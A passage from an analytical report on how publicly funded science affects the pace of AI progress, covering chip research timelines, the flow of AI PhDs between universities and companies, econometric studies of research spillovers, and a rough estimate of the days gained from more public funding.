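Epoch AI's measure also leaves out gains from less precise arithmetic. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. Training compute counts both kinds of operation equally. If developers had halved the precision of their training runs once over three years, operations per dollar would have grown about 1.88 times a year instead of 1.49, and cheaper computing would account for 39 percent of the growth in training compute. That gain is hard to repeat because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left to shrink further, according to Epoch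 AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Another breakdown does not use prices. Epoch AI estimated that each year, chips in large training runs became 1.41 times faster, while developers used 1.69 times as many chips and trained for 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27 percent of the growth in training compute, which roughly agrees with the price-based breakdown.

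Cheaper computing accounts for a quarter of the growth in training compute but a smaller share of AI progress as a whole. If software efficiency improves three- to tenfold a year, cheaper computing accounts for only 10 to 15 percent of the growth in effective compute. These shares may understate the importance of better chips, because cheaper computing probably caused some of the higher spending. At the P100's performance per dollar, a $100 million training run on GB300s would cost $3.7 billion, and few investors would have paid that much before the technology was proven.

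Basic research doesn't deserve credit for the whole quarter either. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes faster chips to more transistors, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI. Much of that is engineering done inside companies, and no estimate separates its contribution from that of the underlying science.

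### Who does chip research now

Companies dominate the last stages. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading ones, and ASML supplies the EUV machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that surrounds the processor. Stanford HAI points out that newcomers at every stage would need decades of expertise and a lot of capital.

Research further from production often draws on both public and private money. Imec, a research center in Leuven, Belgium, receives support from the Flemish government and fees from chip companies, which can test new processes there on shared equipment. Universities also still work on new devices, sometimes with funding from companies. In 2016, Intel, TSMC and GlobalFoundries were funding research at Berkeley on successors to the FinFET, according to Tech Design Forum's *R&D funding* (2016).

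The main recent American program is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion for factory subsidies and about $11 billion for research programs at the Commerce Department. A new factory can increase the number of chips for sale within a few years without improving their design. Research may improve every later chip, though it does nothing for the current shortage.

For the next few models, chip supply may matter more than new physics. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shortages of memory and of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, limited AI chip production in 2025. A better transistor would not have relieved either shortage.

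### What could matter within ten years

If a transistor idea that won funding in 2026 took as long as the FinFET, it would reach production in 2040 and AI chips in 2045. For device research to matter by 2036, it must therefore already have produced a working prototype or be close to one. The FinFET's nearest successor, a transistor whose gate surrounds the channel, is already entering production. After that, chipmakers hope to stack transistors. ZURB, a design company, reports that IBM's version could extend progress by 10 to 15 years, but this forecast is secondhand and nobody has yet mass-produced the technology.

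A working prototype can also go years without reaching production. In 2016 Hu was promoting the negative-capacitance transistor, which uses a special material in its gate to run at a lower voltage (Merritt, 2016, *FinFET's Father Forecasts Future*). Ten years later, leading AI chips still don't use it.

Research on packaging, cooling, memory materials and optical links between chips has a better chance of helping soon, because it addresses current shortages and its results can often be used with existing transistors. Research on computer architecture may help even sooner. At Brook's pace, a new way of organising AI calculations published by a university in 2026 could be in a product by 2029 and in wide use by 2034.

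Research in physics and materials science has a large but slow effect on AI, while research on chip architecture and programming affects it sooner. More public money for transistor research would probably have almost no effect on frontier models this decade. It could have a substantial effect in the 2040s, if companies would not have done the same work themselves.

Cheaper computing would become more important if spending growth slowed. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they use a much larger share of the world's chips. If training compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, cheaper computing would account for 44 percent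 of the growth instead of 25 percent.

The estimate could fall if a breakdown of Blackwell's gains showed that most came from packaging and chip design, and little from smaller or better transistors. It could also fall if company archives showed that Hitachi or Intel was close to a fin transistor fit for mass production before Berkeley published in 1999, because DARPA's contract would then have sped up the FinFET's arrival very little.

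## Researchers trained at universities and hired by companies

Public agencies helped fund Ian Buck's doctoral research at Stanford, and Nvidia then hired him to develop CUDA. Nvidia could read the Stanford papers for free, but it also wanted someone who already knew how to do the work.

Public grants often fund the doctoral training of researchers whom companies later hire. A government agency gives a professor a grant, and the professor uses part of it to pay doctoral students as research assistants. The students spend five years or more designing experiments, writing code and publishing papers. The grant is officially for research results, but it also trains the students, and a company can then hire them without having paid for that training.

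In 2013, Google hired the two students who created AlexNet and their professor, Geoffrey Hinton. OpenAI paid one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. AI researchers also come from other sciences. Jared Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University when he led the 2020 work on scaling laws, and government AI budgets do not include grants for training physicists.

### How many AI researchers have doctorates

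About 42 percent of the leading AI authors and inventors in the United States have a PhD, according to Stanford HAI, and another 34 percent have a master's degree. In 2024, American universities awarded only about 6,000 doctorates in fields related to AI software, compared with 95,000 master's degrees and 121,000 bachelor's degrees. The 42 percent figure probably exaggerates the value of a doctorate, because the data identify people partly by their research papers, which doctoral students learn to write.

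The share is similar at Anthropic, at about half of the technical staff, according to its recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*. About half had no earlier machine learning experience, and some never went to college. Requirements vary by job, and Anthropic has asked for a master's degree or PhD in at least one advertisement for research on model design and training.

Some of the most important contributors did their work without a doctorate. Alec Radford was first author on OpenAI's original GPT paper. Noam Shazeer and Aidan Gomez helped invent the Transformer, Gomez while he was an undergraduate intern at Google. All three had studied at a university.

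### Where new graduates go

The Computing Research Association surveys North American computing departments each year about their new PhDs. The table uses the survey's figures for new PhDs who specialized in AI in the United States and Canada, as Stanford HAI reports them. It leaves out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other kinds of work.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry's share |
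|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 201 | 67% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

The total number of graduates rose by 22 percent between 2022 and 2024. Academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates. The number entering industry was nearly flat, so industry's share fell by 12 percentage points. These Stanford HAI figures differ slightly from its summary, in which it says that industry's share stayed flat and that all of the growth went to academia.

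Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities. But two years is a short period, and some of the academic jobs are probably temporary research posts whose holders will join companies later. The longer-term movement towards industry is clear. Eastwood reports that only about 20 percent of AI PhDs went to industry in the early 2000s, and that industry hiring has risen eightfold since 2006 while the number of research faculty has stayed roughly flat.

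Pay explains much of industry's attraction for researchers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their jobs and earnings. Between 2001 and 2021, the threshold for the top 1 percent of earners in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while the threshold in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

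Those records end before the recent bidding for AI staff. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some experienced researchers seven- or eight-figure salaries, and Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) said new PhDs were being offered pay at levels that companies once reserved for directors and executives.

Companies also use universities to identify good researchers. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, tested this with submissions to a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, and compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 3 percentage points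 after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

Universities are useful to companies partly because their admissions process identifies talented people. Studies of what happens when professors leave give some evidence that the teaching matters as well. If universities only selected people who would have become good researchers anyway, companies could replace them with a hard entrance test.

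### Professors who leave

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded startups. About 14 professors left each year, far fewer than the 162 new AI PhDs who entered industry in 2018, but one professor may teach hundreds of students.

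They then looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI startups. Graduating classes produced fewer founders, and those founders raised less money, when more tenured AI professors had left four to six years before graduation. An increase of one standard deviation in departures was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer founders and 20 percent less early funding, or about $1.66 million. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, which makes sense if those students had already learned from the professors.

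Other explanations fit less well. Professors' departures did not reduce the number of startups in other kinds of information technology, which a general decline at the university would have done. The affected universities also did not attract fewer winners of prestigious AI fellowships to their PhD programmes, so a loss of strong applicants is unlikely to be the cause. The effect was strongest for master's and PhD graduates and for departures of deep learning professors, as one would expect if students were missing out on advanced knowledge.

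The study is fairly good evidence that professors teach skills that students do not easily pick up elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because it covers startups, including many in robotics and image processing, and ends in 2018. Online courses and public code have improved since then. A professor who joins Google also starts contributing to its research immediately, so departures could speed up frontier AI for several years before the loss of teaching slowed it down.

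*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) measured the flow of researchers between universities and companies. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, it found that those who moved to industry gained citations only temporarily. A 2025 follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that highly cited scholars from leading institutions were especially likely to move, and that their later work tended to be less novel and have less impact.

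Schneier's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with average citations ten years into theirs. Universities are therefore losing people who could have supervised students for another three decades.

Researchers who move to industry also publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to industry with academics who changed universities, so that both groups had been willing to move. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year than the other group, but their patents had risen more than sixfold. Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall of 57 percent after five years, compared with researchers who took tenure-track jobs. They estimate that the public loses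 about 1,050 AI papers and 1,980 other computer science papers a year.

The estimate would be too high if researchers, hoping to impress employers, publish more than usual just before they move. Researchers who publish less after moving may also still be advancing the frontier with methods that their companies keep secret. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the large companies went on to produce more highly cited AI papers but fewer highly cited papers in other areas of computer science. The drop in publishing mainly hurts outsiders, who can no longer build on most of what these researchers do.

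### Foreign students and migration

Many of the researchers American universities train come from abroad. According to Stanford HAI, 55 percent of new PhDs and 67 percent of new master's graduates in AI-software fields in 2024 were not US residents. Foreign-born people made up about 55 percent of AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021, up from 49 percent in the previous decade, based on Akcigit and colleagues' figures. Their share rose even though the number of US-born researchers in industry grew by roughly 4,300 between the two decades.

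That supply now looks less secure. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent drop in the last year. But its detailed figures measure net flow (arrivals minus departures), so some of the fall may come from more people leaving. Net flow averaged about 325 people a month at its peak in 2022 and 26 a month in 2025. The data also exclude talent in China, which has been a major source of researchers for American companies.

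Even so, a net gain of 26 a month is only about 310 a year, in a country with around 220,000 leading AI authors and inventors. If the net gain stays that low, growth in the American AI workforce will have to come almost entirely from people already in the country, including foreign students who stay after graduating. Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged applications.

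Researchers who study or work outside the United States can still contribute to frontier AI. Data on the education of people behind frontier models are scarce, but DeepSeek's papers list their contributors. Nearly all of the more than 200 researchers in Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for education or work. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* reports that only 24 percent had ties to the United States, and that most of those had spent just one year there.

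The few DeepSeek contributors with American experience seem to have been unusually strong. In a later update, Johnston and Zegart's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* identified 80 contributors who had worked or studied at an American institution. They averaged 4,108 citations each, more than any other group, and most now work in China. American public money probably helped train some of them.

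DeepSeek shows that a company can reach or approach the frontier without relying much on American universities. Its staff came from Chinese universities, which are mostly public, so its success is not evidence that a company can do without universities altogether. Cutting American doctoral places would therefore harm the United States more than it would slow AI worldwide, especially if the students went to other countries. It would still slow AI worldwide somewhat, because researchers who end up where advanced chips are scarce may get less done.

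### Whether companies could train people themselves

Companies could easily afford to train AI specialists. Suppose a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, including supervision, and takes five years to finish. Training 442 AI PhDs each year, the number in the 2024 table, would mean supporting 2,210 students at a time, at a cost of $221 million a year. That is about 6 percent of the lowest estimate of what OpenAI alone spent on research staff in 2025. Training the wider group of 6,000 AI-software PhDs each year would cost about $3 billion a year, which the industry as a whole could still afford.

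Each company would prefer someone else to pay for general research training, because trained employees can leave. A company that spends five years teaching someone to do research may lose that person to a rival that spent nothing on training and can therefore offer higher pay. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. At present, governments and universities pay for general training.

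Companies already provide some training where they can benefit quickly. Anthropic's *Join our team* advertises fellowships in reinforcement learning and fellowships for people with a science or engineering background. If half of the technical staff arrived without machine learning experience, many of them must have learned it on the job. But they had already been taught other skills, and a physicist can learn machine learning in months only after years of studying mathematics.

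If universities shrank gradually, companies would probably expand such programmes and hire more people with bachelor's or master's degrees. They have the chips, the data and most of the experienced researchers, so their training in current methods might be better than a university's. They would be worse at training people in approaches that few companies want to pay for, such as recurrent networks in the late 1990s. They would also lose the open competition to publish conference papers, which now helps them choose whom to hire.

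### How soon a smaller cohort would matter

If American universities admitted fewer doctoral students from autumn 2027, the first smaller class would graduate in about 2032. Companies might not notice even then, because they can outbid universities, so the shortage would appear first among the people who teach the next generation. A 20 percent cut would reduce a class of 442 to 354. If companies still hired 288 of them, that would leave only 66 for universities and government, compared with 154 in 2024.

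The table below shows a worse case for companies, in which they hire a fifth fewer new graduates from 2032 and cannot replace them from elsewhere. It assumes that the same share of research staff leaves each year and that new graduates would normally replace them all, keeping staff numbers constant.

| New graduates as a share of research staff each year | Staff shortfall in 2032 | 2034 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
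| 10% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 20% | 4% | 10% | 13% |

Even here, the loss is small before the mid-2030s. Sudden cuts to existing grants could have the opposite effect at first, by pushing students and professors out of universities and into companies. Changes to immigration rules take effect faster than changes to admissions, since a visa refusal can keep out someone who has already finished training.

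By 2032, AI may also change how many researchers companies need. Doctoral students spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, which AI agents can increasingly do. Stanford HAI links automation to a weaker job market for new computer science graduates. Undergraduate computer science enrolment at American four-year universities fell by 11 percent between 2024 and 2025. Employment of the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024, although AI hiring overall has grown.

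Software jobs are an imperfect guide to research jobs. Agents could make good researchers more valuable by carrying out far more of their ideas, and the pay offers of 2025 suggest that companies still considered such researchers scarce. But researchers usually learn which ideas are worth testing by doing junior work. If companies stop hiring beginners because agents are cheaper, they may depend even more on universities for people with that judgement, unless agents acquire it first.

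Companies hired about the same number of new AI PhDs each year from 2022 to 2024, but that period was too early to show that agents were replacing them. OpenAI's R&D spending more than doubled in 2025, so if companies are still hiring only about 290 new AI PhDs a year in 2026, their research will have become much less dependent on new doctoral graduates.

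## What economists have measured about spillovers from public science

Economists have spent decades measuring how companies respond to public research, mostly in medicine and manufacturing. They have good evidence that public science raises private invention in some fields and productivity across the whole economy. None of the main studies measures its effect on AI models.

### Why companies underinvest in basic research

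Companies underinvest in research because much of the benefit spills over to others, as Richard Nelson argued in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Suppose a project costs $10 million and its results would be worth $30 million to everyone who could use them. A company that expects to collect a quarter of that, or $7.5 million, will turn the project down, even though society would have a net gain of $20 million. Underinvestment is worst in basic research, because nobody knows in advance what it will be good for and the eventual uses often lie outside the company's business.

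Companies seem to produce more research when they use it in their own inventions, and less when rivals use it. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) found this pattern in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, which examined 800,000 papers by company researchers and the patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015.

The theory predicts that companies will do too little research, but not how much more they would invent if governments did some of it for them. To find out, economists have to estimate what would have happened without the public money.

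### Citations from patents to papers

Patents cite earlier work relevant to the invention, often including scientific papers. Fleming, Greene and colleagues (2019), in *Government-Funded Research Increasingly Fuels Innovation*, used these citations to study every US patent by American inventors since 1926. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged federal support, or if it cited a paper or patent that did. The share of patents relying on federal research rose to a peak of 30 percent in 2011 and was 28.2 percent, or 45,220 patents, in 2017. Startups relied on federal research more than other companies did. Between 1976 and 2016, 34.6 percent of patents from venture-backed companies cited it, compared with 21.7 percent of all company patents.

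*The Dual Frontier* (2017), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, traces chains of citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. If a patent cites a paper, the distance between them is 1. If that paper cites an older one, the older paper is at distance 2. These chains connected 61 percent of the patents to at least one earlier paper, and 80 percent of the papers that had been cited at least once to a later patent. The typical distance was two to four steps. Computer science was among the fields closest to patents and mathematics among the farthest, so a count of direct citations gives mathematics little credit. But a paper four steps from a patent may have contributed almost nothing to it.

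Even direct citations are a poor record of the science inventors used, and counts of them can be too low or too high. *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, by Arts and Melluso, reviews several surveys of inventors. In some, 30 to 65 percent of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on science cited no papers. In others, inventors said that 50 to 70 percent of the papers their patents cited had not been important.

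Arts and Melluso searched the full text of 7.7 million patents for phrases that had first appeared in scientific papers. "Generative adversarial network", the name of an AI method from the University of Montreal, is among the phrases that recent patents reuse most often. By this test, 96 percent of patents reuse at least one scientific idea, but the test is too easy to pass to be very informative, because an engineer can write "polyethylene glycol" without drawing on the work of the chemist who first used the term. A more useful finding is that the median cited paper was nine years old when the inventor applied for the patent, while the median reused phrase was 46 years old.

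All this work shows that inventors draw on public research, but it cannot show what they would have done without it, as Fleming and colleagues acknowledge. Their study also leaves out inventions that companies keep as trade secrets.

### Chance variation in medical grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) rank grant applications by score and fund them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above the cutoff are about as good as those just below it, so luck largely decides which win. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used that luck to estimate how grants affect patenting by drug and biotechnology companies.

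They divided medical research into areas, each combining a disease with a scientific approach. If an area had four applications close to the funding cutoff, they expected two to win. If three won, the area had received a windfall of one grant, worth $1.6 million on average. They then checked whether areas with windfalls later produced more company patents, counting all patents on related subjects, even those that cited no NIH research. The result therefore accounts for any company research that public money displaced.

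An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents. About half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, which is the kind of spillover Nelson and Arrow had in mind.

Economists usually express such results as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an outcome when its cause rises by 1 percent. The average area received $40.6 million and was linked to 24.8 company patents. An extra $10 million is a 24.6 percent increase in funding, and 2.7 patents is a 10.8 percent increase in patents:

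elasticity = 10.8 / 24.6 = 0.44

If funding for an area rises by 10 percent, company patents should therefore rise by about 4.4 percent.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 5.4 patents. Azoulay and colleagues also compared areas using all differences in funding, whether or not they came from luck, and found 3.2 extra patents with a much smaller margin of error. That comparison is more likely to be biased, since the NIH may give more money to areas that were already promising.

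Medicine is also an unusual case. Patents are the main way drug companies profit from their research, so patents track their inventions fairly well. The NIH paid for 28 percent of American medical research in 2008, a far larger share than the US government's share of spending on AI research today.

### Government budgets and productivity

Patents leave out much of what research does for the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, instead studied productivity growth, the growth in output that more workers, machines and buildings cannot explain. They collected postwar decisions about research budgets at five large federal agencies and used the historical record to identify major changes that were unlikely to be responses to the economy or to new technology. They tracked American productivity for up to 15 years after each change, using data from 1948 to 2021.

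Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when higher nondefense R&D budgets increased the government's accumulated stock of R&D by 1 percent, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 percent. The effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Part of it came from other public investment that followed, such as new university buildings and roads. Excluding that part, they estimate that productivity rose by 0.11 percent.

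Such a small elasticity still implies a very high return, because the stock of government R&D is small compared with the economy. It averaged about 6.6 percent of GDP, so an extra dollar of it adds roughly

0.11 / 0.066 = $1.67 of output a year

The published version of *The Returns to Government R&D* estimates a return of 140 to 210 percent a year. An earlier version gave 150 to 300 percent, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. The results for defense research were too imprecise to support any conclusion.

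The return is an average across many kinds of research, including vaccines and rockets. Most of the extra nondefense money went to NASA, the next largest share went to the NIH, and computer science received little. The elasticity also applies to a stock that builds up over many years. If that stock loses 15 percent of its value a year, a common assumption, a permanent 10 percent rise in the research budget increases the stock by only 1.5 percent in the first year and 5.6 percent after five years.

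### What happens after cuts

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. Babina, He and colleagues open *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023) with this example and ask whether private money is a good replacement.

Economists obtained records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017 and linked about 18,000 people on those grants to tax records, patents and papers. They then compared researchers in narrow fields where federal funding had temporarily fallen by at least 40 percent with those in fields that had never had such a cut.

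After a funding cut, a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech startup fell by about 80 percent of the average rate, mainly because fewer graduate students and postdocs founded one. Publications fell by 15 percent, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more highly cited. The chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents were of lower quality.

Researchers partly replaced the lost grants with company money. In fields that received any private funding, that funding rose by 29 percent, and total funding per researcher fell by only 14 percent. But federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company, while contracts with companies often give the sponsor broad rights. When a private company owned one of the patents, that company had funded the researcher in over 40 percent of cases, compared with the 1.6 percent expected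 by chance.

The elasticity of publications with respect to funding depends on which funding we use. Publications fell by 15 percent after a cut of at least 40 percent to the field's funding, which gives an elasticity of less than 0.4. The researchers' own funding fell by 14 percent, which gives an elasticity of about 1. The publication data come from PubMed, which mainly covers biomedical papers, so they provide little evidence about computer science. The study follows university researchers, so it does not show whether companies invented less.

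Lasting cuts may have different effects from temporary ones. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) studied the US military's withdrawal from university research. Military funding for this research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities employed fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Many young scientists who had relied on military funding moved to industry, and some patented more. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defense patents that drew on science rose at first, so a study that ended after five years could have concluded that the cuts had helped. These patents then went into a long decline.

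### Trained people, university patents and papers

A grant can produce papers, trained researchers and inventions that a university patents. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, tried to separate the effects of these on 3,372 American companies listed on the stock market between 1986 and 2015. For each company, they estimated how much relevant public science was available:

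- papers from outside companies, in the scientific fields where the company had recently published
- new PhDs, judged by how closely their dissertations resembled the company's patents
- university patents, in the technical classes where the company had recently patented

A promising new technology attracts universities and companies at the same time, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The team therefore needed changes in public research that were unrelated to technology. Congressional subcommittees decide how much each federal agency can spend, and the balance of parties on a subcommittee helps predict the amount. When that balance changes, so does the amount of science relevant to companies working in fields the agency funds. The team used only these predicted changes in funding to estimate the elasticities below.

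| Company outcome | New PhDs | University patents | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.34 | −0.26 | 0.02 |
| Scientific papers | 0.14 | −0.16 | −0.01 |
| R&D spending | 0.23 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| Eminent scientists employed | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

Companies did more research when more relevant PhDs graduated and less when universities patented more. Papers had a very small effect on hiring, but none of the other estimates for papers differs clearly from zero. The estimated effect of university patents on R&D spending falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

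These elasticities imply 26 percent more company patents if the number of relevant PhDs doubles, and 16 percent fewer if university patents double. Arora and colleagues report larger effects, 53 percent more patents and 51 percent fewer, for an increase of one standard deviation, which is a rise to between 2.5 and 3 times the average. They multiplied each elasticity by the whole percentage increase, which is accurate only for small changes. Compounding the elasticities over the same increases gives 37 percent more patents and 24 percent fewer.

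University inventions could displace company research in two ways. A company might license an invention instead of developing its own, which would save money and raise the company's value. Or a startup might use the invention to compete with the company, which would lower its value. Companies' stock market value fell relative to their assets when universities patented more in their fields, which suggests competition. Society may still gain, since the startup's product exists even if the older company does less research.

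CSIS asserts, without giving an estimate, that public and private R&D are "complements, not substitutes" in AI as in other fields, meaning that more of one encourages more of the other. Fieldhouse and Mertens found some support for this in the whole economy, where private R&D rose slightly after increases in nondefense budgets. The company data suggest that the effect depends on what the public money produces, with trained people encouraging company research and university patents discouraging it.

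### How far to trust the result on papers

The finding that companies ignore papers is tentative, partly because papers are the most crudely measured of the three. The team matched PhDs to companies by the text of their dissertations, but matched papers using only 25 broad scientific fields. The measure therefore counts all chemistry papers as relevant to a company that needs only one kind of chemistry, which could hide a real effect. More than half of the yearly company records have no relevant papers, usually because the company had not published recently, although the result is much the same for companies that did publish.

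The study also relates each company's output to the papers available one year earlier. That is too soon for most science to affect output, because the median paper cited in a patent is nine years old. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, the version published in *Management Science*, is more careful about timing and says that papers bring little direct "contemporaneous" response on average.

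A PhD graduate who joins a company brings ideas from hundreds of papers and knows which results are reliable, so some of the measured benefit of PhDs probably comes from published research. If a government kept funding PhDs but stopped funding papers, students would have little to learn from.

The estimated negative effect of university patents on company patenting depends heavily on the method. In the simple comparison, companies patented slightly more when universities did. The estimate turned negative when the team used changes in federal budgets to isolate the effect of university patents. It stayed negative with either predicted or actual budgets, and with other measures of university invention. This consistency is reassuring, but all of these checks relied on budget data.

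The effects also varied widely between companies. Among those in the top tenth for novel patents, university patents barely discouraged the companies' own patenting, and the elasticity for new PhDs rose to 0.39. Papers had more effect in the life sciences. This helps reconcile the study with the NIH results, which cover only medicine and include small private companies as well as large listed ones.

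### The range of elasticities and delays

| Study | Cause | Outcome | Elasticity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | NIH grants | Company patents | 0.44 | No fixed delay |
| Arora and colleagues | New PhDs | Company patents | 0.34 | Up to about 5 years |
| Arora and colleagues | University patents | Company patents | −0.26 | 1 year |
| Arora and colleagues | Papers | Company patents | About 0 | 1 year |
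| Babina and colleagues | Federal funding for a field | Researchers' own papers | Under 0.4 | A few years |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Stock of government R&D | Productivity | 0.1 to 0.2 | 8 to 15 years |

It would be wrong to average these figures, because they measure different outcomes, such as patents, papers and productivity. For company invention, the best-supported positive estimates are between 0.3 and 0.45, for medical grants and trained people. For the whole economy, 0.1 to 0.2 is reasonable. At these values, a 10 percent increase in public science would raise the outcome by 1 to 4.5 percent. Most of the evidence on timing suggests a delay of about a decade. The PhD estimate suggests a shorter delay, but it counts from graduation and leaves out the five or more years of training before that.

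### Whether the results apply to AI

The weakest part of this evidence is its use of patents to measure invention. AI developers keep most of their methods secret, and a company's use of free university code usually doesn't appear in patents. For example, Meta trained LLaMA faster by using FlashAttention, but a patent count would not have shown that benefit. Barnett's catalogue of the methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 is a better record of what developers borrowed. Like the work on patent citations, however, it cannot show what the companies would have done without the university papers.

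University inventions seem to hurt established companies because patents let a startup or a rival keep others from using the discovery. University AI researchers more often release a paper and code that anyone can use, so their inventions probably hurt established companies less, and their papers probably have a stronger effect than the near-zero average. AI companies also employ many people who can read a technical paper and test its idea the same week. Arora and colleagues treat AI as an exception to companies' general retreat from research, noting that companies' share of papers at one leading machine learning conference rose from 10 percent in 2004 to 30 percent in 2016.

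Public knowledge may still bring a company little lasting advantage. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi found in *First-Mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science* that companies earn small returns on average from using public science, because competitors can use it too. The first company to use a discovery did better, and companies that took part in research were more likely to be first. A frontier developer with a large research staff is well placed to move first, but part of the advantage in the study came from broader patents, which matter less in AI. Which company benefits makes little difference to the pace of AI as a whole.

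The delays should be shorter for AI methods because researchers post papers and code online months before formal publication. An estimate of 8 to 15 years is far too long for a method like FlashAttention, but it is still reasonable for research that contributes to AI through chips or the training of new scientists.

The standard case for public funding, that companies underinvest in research, is weak for work that makes current models cheaper to train. A method that cut computing use by 2 percent would have saved OpenAI about $210 million on the $10.6 billion of research computing it bought from Microsoft in 2025. The company would gladly pay $10 million to develop such a method even if every rival copied it the next day. The case is much stronger for approaches that might not work for 15 years, and for subjects such as safety testing, where much of the benefit goes to people who are not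 the company's customers.

The small number of frontier developers also gives each more reason to do research, because a company with a large share of the market collects more of the benefit from its own discoveries. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found that in an earlier period of American industry, large companies near the technological frontier, in industries with few competitors, were the most likely to invest in science, especially where American universities had fallen behind. Today's AI companies fit this description well, so extra public money for the work they already do would add less than the averages suggest.

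There are also too few developers to use the usual statistical methods. Arora and colleagues needed thousands of companies to estimate their elasticities, and their sample could not have included OpenAI, which was not listed on the stock market, or Anthropic, which did not yet exist. The estimate for trained people probably applies to AI better than the others. The effect holds in every industry the team examined, is larger for companies at the frontier, and is consistent with the separate finding that universities produced fewer AI founders after their professors left. However, the estimate comes from a time when new researchers did not compete with AI agents.

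Recent changes in American science budgets may let economists test for spillovers directly. They could compare AI research areas where grants fell sharply with areas where they did not, and track the code that companies adopt instead of the patents they file.

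## What more or less public science would do to the pace of AI

Under mid-range assumptions, a 10 percent rise in public funding for university AI research would bring frontier models forward by about nine days over five years. This estimate multiplies four uncertain numbers and omits some of the ways science contributes to AI, but it still shows which disagreements substantially change the answer.

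### Nine days in five years

On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of training compute plus the rate of software progress. Universities supply part of the software progress. This gives

change in the pace of AI = s × u × e × x

Here s is software's share of all progress, u is the universities' share of software progress, e is the elasticity of university research with respect to funding, and x is the change in funding. Suppose software accounts for half of progress and universities for 19 percent of software progress, their share of the methods in Barnett's catalogue. An elasticity of 0.5 is slightly above the best estimates for company patents. If funding rises by 10 percent, the result is

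0.5 × 0.19 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.00475

Progress is then about 0.475 percent faster, which over five years (1,826 days) adds up to 8.7 days. At the end of the period, developers would have models about nine days sooner than they otherwise would.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low value | Days gained | High value | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
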